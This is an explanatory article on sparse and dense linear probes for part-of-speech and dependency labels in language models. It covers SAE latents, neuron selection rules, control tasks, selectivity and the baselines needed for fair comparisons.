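# Sparse and dense linear probes for syntactic labels in language models

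## What do a sparse probe and a dense probe each measure?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as the word class of each word, from the numbers that a language model computes while processing the text. Researchers train probes to find out what information those numbers carry. A dense probe may put weight on every number at a given point in the model, while a sparse probe may put weight on only a few, and the researcher sets how few. A sparse probe that predicts almost as well as a dense one may be evidence that the model keeps the information in one small place. The strength of that evidence depends largely on which numbers the probe could choose from and on what "in one place" means.

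Syntactic labels make a convenient test case. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) chose word classes because they are discrete and linguists annotate them independently of any model.

### Tokens, the residual stream and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer in a stack then updates the vector at each token position by computing something from it and adding the result back. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own but lets all the layers exchange information. The models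 discussed here process text from left to right, so the vector at a word reflects only that word and the text before it.

Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, who proposed sparse probing for transformer language models, concentrate on the MLP layers. Leaving attention aside, an MLP layer does this to the residual stream vector $h$:

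$$a = \sigma(W_{in}\,\gamma(h) + b_{in}), \qquad h_{new} = h + W_{out}\,a + b_{out}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a normalization step, the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. Each coordinate of $a$ is a neuron. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward to interpret. That difficulty led researchers to look for better coordinates with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In an early example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. An SAE is a small separate network with two parts. In its simplest form, the encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of non-negative numbers $z$, most of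 them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = b + Dz = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each coordinate $z_j$ is a latent, and the column $d_j$ of $D$ is its direction in activation space. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give a common training objective:

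$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\right]$$

The squared term penalizes poor reconstruction. The term $\Omega(z)$, often the sum of the absolute values of the latents, penalizes using many latents at once, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the squared term. TopK SAEs drop $\Omega(z)$ and instead keep a fixed number of latents per token. Neither version includes a term for grammar. An SAE can have a very large number of latents. The one that Bondielli and colleagues used maps the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream in LLaMA-3-8B to 131,072 latents.

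From here on, a unit is any single coordinate that a sparse probe may select, either a neuron or a latent.

### Treebank labels

The labels come from treebanks, collections of sentences with a syntactic analysis for every word. Universal Dependencies is an annotation scheme for treebanks in many languages. It has 17 part-of-speech tags and 37 dependency relations, each of which links a word to its grammatical head. One of the sample sentences in Universal Dependencies' *CoNLL-U Format* is short enough to show whole:

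| Word | Part-of-speech tag | Head | Dependency relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | PRON (pronoun) | have | nsubj (subject) |
| have | VERB | none | root |
| no | DET (determiner) | clue | det |
| clue | NOUN | have | obj (object) |
| . | PUNCT (punctuation) | have | punct |

A tag describes one word, but a relation also involves a second word, the head. A probe that receives only the activation at "no" has to predict "det" before the model has processed the head, "clue".

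A model may split a treebank word into several tokens. Bondielli and colleagues use the activation at the leftmost token, reasoning that the word's identity first becomes available there. In a left-to-right model, however, that activation cannot depend on the suffix that follows, and in English the suffix often indicates the word class.

### Scoring a probe

With 17 tags, the usual approach is one-versus-rest classification, which trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each tag. This lets each tag have its own set of units, but it also makes most of the tasks imbalanced, since any one tag covers a minority of tokens. Plain accuracy is then a poor score. If 80 tokens in 1,000 are determiners, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 92% of the time.

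Gurnee and colleagues use F1 as their main score for this reason. Precision is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct, recall is the share of the true cases that it finds, and

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose there are 80 determiners, and the probe marks 100 tokens as determiners, 72 of them correctly. Precision is 72/100 = 0.72, recall is 72/80 = 0.9, and F1 is 0.8. Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over all the tags, so a rare tag counts as much as a common one.

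F1 depends on the threshold between "yes" and "no", but AUC does not. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random determiner higher than a random other token, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The two metrics can differ considerably for rare tags, so a gap in F1 is not interchangeable with a gap in AUC. For example, a probe that wrongly accepts 5% of the 920 other tokens makes 46 false alarms. These barely lower its AUC, but they greatly lower its precision, and therefore its F1, because there are only 80 determiners to find.

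### The two probes and the gap at k

Both probes compute a weighted sum of the activations $x$ and turn it into a probability, usually by logistic regression:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + c)}}$$

In a dense probe, the weight vector $w$ can have a non-zero entry for every unit. In a k-sparse probe, at most $k$ entries can be non-zero, so the prediction depends on at most $k$ units. Choosing those units is a separate search problem, and a bad search makes the number of units needed look larger than it is.

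Write $S_{dense}$ for the dense probe's score and $S_k$ for the score of the k-sparse probe on the same labels and test data. The gap at $k$ is

$$G(k) = S_{dense} - S_k$$

One can also turn the question round and ask for the smallest $k$ that comes within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the dense score:

$$k_\varepsilon = \min\{k : S_k \ge S_{dense} - \varepsilon\}$$

Whether "k units are enough" depends on the margin, meaning how far the sparse probe's F1 may fall below the dense probe's, so the claim is indefinite unless the margin is given. Suppose a dense probe has an F1 of 0.93, and sparse probes reach 0.70 with one unit, 0.88 with four and 0.92 with sixteen. Of those three sizes, the smallest sufficient one is four with a margin of 0.05 and sixteen with a margin of 0.02.

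The gap is also hard to interpret without the dense score, because two probes that both guess at random have a gap of zero. The gap can be negative when there are few training examples, because a dense probe may overfit and the limit on $k$ makes the sparse probe less likely to do so.

Bondielli and colleagues define a similar "number of latents required" that measures coverage instead. They rank the latents by their weight in a probe and count how many are needed so that 95% of the tokens with a given tag activate at least one of them. A latent that fired on every token in the corpus would reach full coverage alone but would not help predict the tag.

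### Why k depends on the coordinates

An activation vector is a point in space, and the same point has different coordinates under different axes. Dense probes are largely indifferent to that choice. Let $M$ be any invertible matrix and replace every activation $x$ by $x' = Mx$. For each old weight vector $w$ there is a new one, $w' = (M^{-1})^{\top}w$, with

$$w' \cdot x' = w \cdot x$$

Every classifier available to a dense probe before the change of coordinates has an equivalent afterward that makes the same predictions. An unregularized dense probe that finds the best fit therefore scores the same in both coordinate systems.

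In practice, most probes penalize large weights, which limits the changes to the inputs that leave their predictions the same. *Characterizing the invariances of learning algorithms using category theory* (2019) shows that ordinary linear regression gives the same predictions after any invertible linear change of the inputs, whereas ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights, does so after rotations but not after rescaling. For a logistic probe without a penalty, the loss has no minimum if some hyperplane separates the training examples perfectly, so the result depends on the training procedure. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves that even then, gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent, gives the same predictions after any rotation of the inputs if the weights start at zero.

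The effect of limiting the number of non-zero weights depends on the choice of axes. The same is true of an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of absolute weights and tends to push many of them to zero. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) points out that reordering the coordinates preserves the result under an L1 penalty, but rotating them can change it. This sensitivity makes such methods useful when the relevant information lies along a few axes. Ng showed in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that, under this condition, the number of training examples that logistic regression needs with an L1 penalty grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features.

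A two-dimensional example shows the effect on $k$. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the label is "yes" whenever $x_1 + x_2 > 0$. A dense probe is right every time, while a probe that uses only $x_1$ or only $x_2$ is right 75% of the time. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the first coordinate $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and a probe that uses only this coordinate is right every time. The rotation reduces the gap between the dense and sparse probes at $k = 1$ from 25 percentage points to zero without changing the information in the data.

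The effect is stronger in high dimensions. If the label depends equally on all of $d$ independent normal coordinates, the best probe on $k$ of them has accuracy $1 - \arccos(\sqrt{k/d})/\pi$. With $d = 4{,}096$, a probe on one coordinate is 50.5% accurate, where chance is 50%, and a probe on 1,024 coordinates is 67% accurate. Sparse probes lose less accuracy on real activations, because their coordinates are correlated and so carry some of the same information.

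Rotating the axes can turn any dense probe into a sparse probe that uses one coordinate. For a dense probe with weight vector $w$, choose a rotation $Q$ whose first row is $w/\lVert w\rVert$. The first coordinate of $Qx$ is then $w \cdot x/\lVert w\rVert$, which is the dense probe's score up to a constant. In the rotated space, $k = 1$ therefore suffices for any label that a linear probe can predict. This reveals nothing new about the model, because the rotation was built from $w$, which was fitted to the labels. A small $k$ is informative only if the axes were defined without access to the labels.

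Neurons and SAE latents both pass that test, because neurons come from the model's training and latents from the SAE's training, and neither uses tags. Unlike a rotation, however, an SAE has a nonlinear encoder and reconstructs activations imperfectly, so a probe on all the latents may not match a dense probe on the original activation. Part of the gap between a sparse probe on latents and that dense probe may therefore come from the SAE itself and would remain at any $k$.

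### Why neurons have preferred axes

Passing the test makes a small $k$ meaningful, but it gives no reason to expect one. For neurons, there is a reason to expect one because the function $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. For example, if $\sigma$ is ReLU, the inputs $(1, -1)$ give the output $(1, 0)$. If the axes are first turned by 45 degrees, the inputs become $(0, -\sqrt{2})$, the output is $(0, 0)$, and the signal is lost. Rotating the neurons of a trained model therefore changes its behaviour. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) draws the usual inference that individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful on their own, though an axis can matter to the computation and still respond to a mixture of things.

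Sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents have preferred axes by design. The encoder applies a ReLU to each latent separately, and rotating the latent vector changes the usual sparsity penalty, just as rotating a probe's weight vector changes its L1 penalty.

The transformer architecture doesn't favor any particular basis for the residual stream. Layers read from the stream and add to it through full matrices, so, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues observe, rotating the stream and adjusting those matrices to match gives an equivalent model. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied such a rotation to a 200-million-parameter model, after replacing its normalization step with one that treats all directions alike. The test loss, about 3.02, barely changed.

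But in the same experiments, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual dimensions in a typical layer of the baseline model showed extreme values, which a random choice of axes would almost never produce. After ruling out other explanations, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attributed these values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately and so treats the stored coordinates as special. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this explanation with a 12-million-parameter model in which the extreme values disappeared when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam.

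Extreme values may be unrelated to language. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested how well single coordinates track linguistic properties in 12 models. For each property, they found the residual coordinate that correlated best with it on training data, then measured the correlation on held-out data. They repeated this after random rotations and after a rotation optimized for this purpose. On pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the original axes gave higher correlations than random ones in all 12 models, but only by 0.018 on average. The optimized rotation gave much higher correlations than either. A single rotation fitted to 16 linguistic tasks together worked about as well as separate rotations for each task.

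That last result illustrates the rotation argument, since anyone who has the targets can build good single coordinates for many properties at once. The original axes have a real but small advantage, which gives little reason to expect a "determiner coordinate" in the residual stream. The evidence about part-of-speech tags is also indirect, because de Varda and colleagues used well-formedness judgements and ratings of word meaning as targets, not part-of-speech labels. Neurons and SAE latents remain better candidates for a sparse probe than residual-stream coordinates.

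### Three meanings of "localized"

Suppose four neurons predict determiners almost as well as a whole layer does. Saying that the model has localized the category could mean that the four neurons suffice to predict the label, that they fire only for determiners, or that the model relies on them when it handles determiners. One of these claims can easily be true when another is false.

A small set of neurons can be sufficient for a probe even when other neurons carry the same information. If fifty neurons each carry a copy of a signal, the probe needs only one. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a search for the sparsest classifier can miss important neurons for this reason.

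A sparse probe can succeed even when none of its units is selective for the label. Gurnee and colleagues found three early-layer neurons whose summed activation separated the phrase "social security" almost perfectly from the other token combinations they observed. Each neuron also fired on many unrelated phrases, but the sum worked because few other phrases activated all three. A sparse probe for determiners can even use a unit that is active on everything except determiners, by giving it a negative weight. Bondielli and colleagues selected a group of SAE latents for each tag and counted the tag as present whenever any latent in the group fired. On simple constructed sentences, this caught 94% of the true cases, but only 19% of the positive answers were correct. Some of the false alarms came from latents that respond to the first token of a sentence, whatever its class.

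Testing whether the model relies on the units requires changing them and measuring the effect on its output. Gurnee and colleagues set a neuron that responds to French text to zero in a 70-million-parameter model, and the model's loss on French sequences rose by 8% on average. In a model of 6.9 billion parameters, zeroing one such neuron raised the loss by 0.2%. A probe's score could not have revealed this difference, because the probe is a separate classifier that the model never runs.

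The gap at $k$ is direct evidence only about sufficiency. At $k = 1$, the F1 score also gives some indication of selectivity because false alarms lower precision, but it reflects only false alarms that occur in the test set and cross the probe's threshold. With several units, F1 is a weaker indication of each unit's selectivity, because one unit's weight can cancel another's mistakes.

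## How are the k units chosen, and which controls does the comparison need?

The best $k$ units are hard to find because there are so many possible sets. In the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, each MLP layer has 16,384 neurons, and there are about $10^{29}$ ways to pick eight of them. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that finding the best subset is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, most of which give each unit a score $s_j$ and keep the $k$ units with the highest scores.

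### Scoring units one at a time

Take determiners as the label. Let $\mu_j^{+}$ be the average activation of unit $j$ over the training tokens that are determiners, and $\mu_j^{-}$ its average over all the others. The simplest rule is the difference of class means:

$$s_j = \left|\mu_j^{+} - \mu_j^{-}\right|$$

This method needs only averages, so it is fast even for a very wide SAE. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used it in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* to choose latents for 113 classification tasks. They then fitted a logistic probe with an L1 penalty on the chosen latents, so the final probe could use fewer than $k$ latents.

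The rule is sensitive to scale. Suppose one latent has an activation of 10 on 30% of determiners and on 10% of other tokens, while another has an activation of 1 on every determiner and 0 on all other tokens. The first scores 2 and the second scores 1, although the second could classify every token correctly by itself. The F-statistic corrects for scale by dividing the variation between the classes by the variation within them.

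Mutual information measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$:

$$s_j = I(X_j; Y) = \sum_{y} \int p(x, y)\,\log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\,dx$$

Rescaling a unit does not change its mutual information with the label. Estimating mutual information takes longer because activations are continuous, and Gurnee and colleagues used an approximation based on nearest neighbors. Mutual information also reflects patterns that a linear probe cannot use. For example, a neuron with middling activations on determiners and either high or low activations on everything else may have a high score, but no single threshold separates the two groups.

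All three rules score each unit separately, so they can fill the set with duplicates. Two latents that both fire on "the" will both score well, but the second adds nothing, whereas a lower-scoring latent for "these" would have added new cases. The rules can also miss units that are useful only in combination. If unit 1 equals the label plus a disturbance, such as the word's position in the sentence, and unit 2 equals the disturbance alone, then subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 recovers the label exactly. But unit 2 is unrelated to the label by itself, so all three rules give it a score of zero.

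### Ranking units by the weights of a probe

A trained probe takes combinations into account. With activations $x_i$ and label $y_i = \pm 1$ at token $i$, the L1-regularized probe solves

$$\min_{w,\,c}\; \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + c)}\right) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

and the score of unit $j$ is $|w_j|$. The penalty discourages the probe from paying for two copies of one signal, and the probe can give unit 2 in the example above a negative weight.

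This rule can choose poorly because it fits each weight jointly with all the others. If the researcher then keeps only the top $k$ units, the reason for a large weight may disappear. In the example, the two units get weights of equal size, so at $k = 1$ the rule might pick unit 2, which is useless alone. The rule also disfavors units with small activations, because they need large weights, which the penalty discourages. When several units are nearly interchangeable, small random variations in the data determine which one gets the weight.

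Bondielli and colleagues count only positive weights, so their ranking leaves out any latent whose activity is evidence against a tag.

Gurnee and colleagues proposed adaptive thresholding, which trains a probe on a large set of units, keeps the units with the largest absolute weights, trains a new probe on those, and repeats until one unit remains. Each probe has a mixture of L1 and squared-weight penalties. Because the weights are refitted at every step, a unit that was useful only in combination with a discarded unit loses its high rank. One run also gives a score at each set size, and Gurnee and colleagues used it to go from $k = 256$ down to $k = 1$. However, the procedure cannot restore a unit that it dropped by mistake.

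### Searching for the best set directly

Optimal sparse probing treats the choice of units and the fitting of weights as a single problem:

$$\min_{w,\,c}\; \sum_i \max\left(0,\, 1 - y_i (w \cdot x_i + c)\right) + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\sum_j w_j^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ non-zero } w_j$$

The first term is the hinge loss of a support vector machine, which is a linear classifier. This loss penalizes examples on the wrong side of a margin. The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty on squared weights.

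Gurnee and colleagues solve this with cutting planes, a method that can prove a set optimal without trying every alternative. Let $z$ be a list of zeros and ones that marks which units the probe may use, and let $f(z)$ be the lowest value of the objective with those units. This function is convex in $z$, so a tangent at any one set $z_t$ gives a lower limit for every other set:

$$f(z) \ge f(z_t) + g_t \cdot (z - z_t)$$

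where $g_t$ is the slope at $z_t$. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Train a probe on some starting set and compute its tangent.
2. Find the set of at most $k$ units that looks most promising according to all the tangents so far.
3. Train a probe on that set and add its tangent to the collection.
4. Repeat until the lower limit from the tangents meets the loss of the best set found. No other set can then do better.

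The proof applies to the training loss for one value of $\gamma$, among the units given to the algorithm. It does not guarantee the highest F1 on test data. The computation can also take too long when $k$ is large, and if the researcher stops it early, there is no proof.

### How much the choice of rule matters

Gurnee and colleagues compared these rules, except adaptive thresholding, on more than 100 features in seven models. The features included parts of speech and dependency relations, as well as programming languages and facts about people. They trained a new logistic probe on the neurons that each rule selected. The table gives test F1 at the best layer, averaged over models and features, with the running time in seconds.

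| Rule | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

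The simplest rule performs nearly as well as the slowest. Ranking units by L1 weight is the worst of the five real rules at $k = 1$ and the best at $k = 8$, as one would expect if the weights are meaningful mainly when the units are used together. At $k = 8$ the rules differ by up to 0.02, so if the margin for sufficiency is also 0.02, the choice of rule can change how many units are judged sufficient.

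The rules agree partly because Gurnee and colleagues first filtered the neurons by difference of means. To save time, they kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference, and only 50 for optimal sparse probing. This filter would have removed a neuron like unit 2 before any of the better rules could select it. They also stopped the optimal search after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached at larger $k$. The filter and the time limit may explain why L1 weights beat a supposedly optimal method at $k = 8$.

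The filter seems to have applied to the random neurons as well, which would make them a stronger baseline than neurons drawn from the whole layer. Still, eight of them reached an F1 of 0.755, so a respectable F1 may have little to do with how the neurons were selected.

### Is a good score due to the ranking or the classifier?

Antverg and Belinkov raised a more general objection to such scores. Researchers had often used the same probe both to rank units and to test the ranking. The score then depends on the quality of the classifier as well as the choice of units, so it can be high for badly chosen units or low for well-chosen ones.

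To separate the effect of the ranking from that of the classifier, Antverg and Belinkov tested each classifier with different rankings. They used the 768 coordinates of the word vectors in multilingual BERT, a model that reads a whole sentence at once, and grammatical attributes in nine languages. One classifier was linear, and the other was a Gaussian classifier, which assumes that each coordinate follows a normal distribution within each class. Each classifier had its own ranking, and a third ranking used differences between class means. Antverg and Belinkov also tested a random ranking and the reverse of each of the three rankings, which put the supposedly worst coordinates first.

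In almost half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, every proper ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed one, as expected. In the rest, a classifier with a random or reversed ranking could beat the other classifier with its own best ranking. In most of the part-of-speech cases, the Gaussian classifier won this way. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this to memorization, which helps with parts of speech because many function words belong to small, closed classes. They also found that with few coordinates, the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, which also suggests that the weights of a full probe are a poor basis for choosing very small sets of coordinates.

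Gurnee and colleagues answer this objection for small $k$ with optimal sparse probing, which can find the provably best set of neurons for a given classifier. In principle, this rules out a poor ranking as the cause of a low score, but their proofs apply only within the 50 neurons that survived the filter, and only when the search finished in time. Their comparison of selection rules answers the objection more simply, by holding the classifier fixed. The gap at $k$ has the same advantage if the dense and sparse probes are both logistic regressions, trained on the same tokens and tuned equally carefully. The rule may still have missed a better set, which would make the gap too large.

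Searching on the test set carries the opposite risk of making the gap too small. Kantamneni and colleagues warn that if they had trained probes on many SAEs and picked the best by test score, SAEs could have appeared to beat the baselines only because of that selection. They therefore chose among methods on validation data. The same precaution applies to the choice of units, layer and penalty.

### Selection is a source of capacity

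A probe with 16 weights sounds too small to memorize anything, and Gurnee and colleagues describe sparse probes as having minimal capacity. But the choice of units also stores information about the labels. The number of ways to choose 16 latents from 131,072 is

$$\binom{131{,}072}{16} = \frac{131{,}072 \times 131{,}071 \times \cdots \times 131{,}057}{16!}$$

Since $131{,}072 = 2^{17}$, the numerator is very close to $(2^{17})^{16} = 2^{272}$. The denominator is $16! \approx 2.09 \times 10^{13} \approx 2^{44.25}$. Therefore

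$$\log_2 \binom{131{,}072}{16} \approx 272 - 44.25 = 227.75$$

Specifying the set takes about 228 bits, not counting the probe's weights. Specifying a separate set for each of the 17 tags takes about 3,870 bits in total.

If all the weights and the threshold are fixed in advance, each set of latents defines one classifier, so 228 bits of selection allow fewer than $2^{228}$ classifiers. Since $n$ tokens have $2^n$ possible labelings, selection alone could fit arbitrary labels on at most 227 tokens. That is small compared with a treebank of 250,000 tokens, but large compared with a training set of a few hundred examples or the number of examples of a rare tag.

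When many units are searched, some will match the labels by chance. Suppose the labels are random and the units are independent and normally distributed. With 100 training tokens, the best of 131,072 units will typically have a correlation of about 0.43 with the labels. With 1,000 tokens, the correlation falls to about 0.14. Held-out data can reveal a chance match, because the unit will predict the labels of new tokens no better than chance.

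Held-out data are less useful for detecting a probe that memorizes words, because the same words recur in the test set. A few words account for most English determiners. If an SAE has separate latents that fire on "the", "a" and "this", a selection rule can pick them all. The sparse probe would then work as a word list and score well on new sentences, even if the model had no general representation of determiners.

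The sparse probe is still less complex than a dense one. At 8 bits per weight, its 16 weights and threshold take 136 bits, and specifying the selected units brings the total to about 364. A dense probe on 4,096 dimensions needs almost 33,000. But a count of weights leaves out the selection, which accounts for most of the sparse probe's bits. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) suggested a related comparison between the length of the code needed to describe a probe and the number of neurons selected.

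The size of the pool also matters when comparing kinds of unit. It takes about 180 bits to specify a choice of 16 neurons from a layer of 16,384, and about 228 bits to specify 16 latents from 131,072. About 228 bits could instead specify 21 neurons.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can memorize. For each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew a random tag and gave it to every occurrence of that word. "Run" might always be a preposition and "the" always an adverb. Nothing about grammar helps with such labels, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. They then defined

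$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Selectivity in this sense is a property of a probe on a given representation, not a measure of whether a single unit fires for only one label.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 model built from recurrent networks that read text in both directions. They used the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank. For dependencies, the probe had to find each word's head, without naming the relation. The corresponding control task gave each word type one of three random rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The results for the first layer, in percent, were:

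| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency head | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency head | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, adding a hidden layer to a linear probe raised accuracy by only 0.1 points but greatly increased its capacity to memorize. Even the linear probe memorized random tags well enough to be right 71% of the time. Restricting its weight matrix to rank 10 lowered that control accuracy to 64.0% but real accuracy only to 97.0%, so much of the original probe's capacity was unnecessary. For dependency heads, the counterpart of a linear probe is a bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words with a single weight matrix. A more flexible probe was clearly more accurate on this task, but its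 selectivity was low, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the representation.

For a sparse probe, the researcher should select the units again using the control labels. If the probe keeps the units chosen for the real tags, the control measures only what 16 weights can memorize and misses the 228 bits from the choice of units. For a yes-or-no probe, a suitable control label is a random set of word types that together are about as frequent as the real tag. For a closed class such as determiners, the set should also include a few very common words, since those are the easiest to memorize.

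*Probing via Prompting* (2022) identifies a weakness in control tasks. A probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, although other tests in the paper suggested that it was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. Although the labels are random, they depend on the word, which the representation may make very easy to identify.

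Hewitt and Liang's own results fit this criticism. The same linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, apparently because word identity is easier to read from the first. An SAE with many word-specific latents would likewise make a control task easy for a sparse probe. Low selectivity would then be partly due to the latents, but it would still mean that a good score on real tags is weak evidence for a general grammatical category.

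Control tasks remain standard, and Bondielli and colleagues included one in their 2026 study of SAE latents.

### Accuracy against complexity

Selectivity compares a probe's accuracy with its capacity at one setting. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argued for examining the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They trained many probes of varying complexity on each representation and kept the Pareto frontier, the probes that no other probe beat on both accuracy and simplicity. The area under this frontier, within a fixed range of complexity, summarizes the representation in one number.

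They measured a linear probe's complexity by the rank of its weight matrix or by the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For probes of any kind, they shuffled the labels of individual tokens and measured how well the probe could fit the shuffled labels on the training set. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control, this gives two occurrences of the same word unrelated labels.

When Pimentel and colleagues measured complexity by the nuclear norm, two representations that ignore context beat BERT on part-of-speech labels at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. One was fastText, which assigns each word a fixed vector, and the other gave every word its own code. A dictionary lookup reached 86% accuracy on English part-of-speech tags and 68% on English dependency labels. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that such tasks are too easy to reveal what contextual models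 add. BERT scored higher than fastText on full dependency parsing, which requires finding the head of every word, with an English area of 0.57 compared with 0.40.

A plot of $S_k$ against $k$ also shows accuracy against complexity, and it has the same advantage over a score at a single $k$. To compare neurons with latents, one could plot selection bits on the horizontal axis instead of $k$. The dictionary result provides a useful reference line for such a plot, the score of a lookup table, because the interesting part of a part-of-speech score is the part above that line.

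### The baselines for a fair comparison

Each baseline tests a different explanation of a sparse probe's score.

| Baseline | Explanation that it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Dense probe on the same layer | The sparse score is low because the layer carries little linearly readable information about the label |
| Dense probe on the embedding layer | The score is high because the word alone gives away the label |
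| Probe on all latents | The sparse probe falls short because the SAE lost information |
| k random latents | Any k latents would do about as well |
| k neurons | The model's own axes would do as well as those of the SAE |
| k principal components | Any label-free change of axes would do as well |

The embedding layer holds the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before it processes context. A baseline built on these vectors can come very close to the full model. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's trained layers with untrained ones on top of its word vectors, a linear probe reached 96.3% on parts of speech, against 97.2% with the trained first layer. The difference was larger on dependency heads, at 79.9% against 89.7%.

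The probe on all latents makes it possible to split the gap into two parts:

$$G(k) = (S_{dense} - S_{all}) + (S_{all} - S_k)$$

The first bracket is the drop in score from replacing the activation with the SAE's code, and the second is the drop from limiting the probe to $k$ latents. Without $S_{all}$, a reader might mistake information that the SAE discarded for information that the model spreads over many latents.

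Random latents are a much weaker baseline than random neurons. In one typical SAE with 73,728 latents, about 160 are active on each token, so the average latent fires on 0.2% of tokens. Sixteen latents drawn at random would together be active on about 3.5% of tokens at most, and the probe's inputs would all be zero on the rest. Beating this baseline therefore proves little, and a fairer one would use random latents that fire about as often as the selected ones.

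Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the SAE itself. In one version they fixed the latents' directions at random values and trained the rest, and in another they fixed the encoder's directions. In a third, the latents' directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting points. These SAEs scored 0.69 on a standard set of sparse-probing tasks, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. The third version still learns something, so it is not a purely random baseline, and the tasks were broader than syntax. But the small difference suggests that a sparse probe can do well partly because there are tens of thousands of thresholded directions to choose from. A high $S_k$ therefore does not establish that the SAE learned the model's own grammatical features.

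Neurons belong to one MLP layer, whereas many SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, which also contains the output of all earlier layers. If 16 latents beat 16 neurons, it may be because the residual stream contains more information. Training a dense probe on the activations at each location shows how much of the difference this accounts for.

Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. As a baseline, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe on the first few components and used validation data to choose how many. But the first 16 components are not necessarily the 16 most useful for predicting a tag. A sparse probe on latents can choose from all the latents, so the matching baseline applies the same selection rule to all the components.

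As a further control, Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe on a random projection, multiplying the activations by a random matrix to obtain $k$ mixtures of all the neurons. If $k$ selected neurons do no better than $k$ random mixtures, the result doesn't support the idea that the information follows the neuron axes. But the random mixtures involve no selection, so part of any difference comes from selecting the neurons.

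### Which piece of a split word?

When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the choice of piece limits what any probe can achieve. In a left-to-right model, the activation at the last piece can reflect the suffix, but the activation at the first piece cannot. For example, if the tokenizer splits "modernity" and "modernize" after "modern" and the preceding text is the same, the activation at "modern" is identical for both words. No probe on that activation, dense or sparse, can tag one as a noun and the other as a verb.

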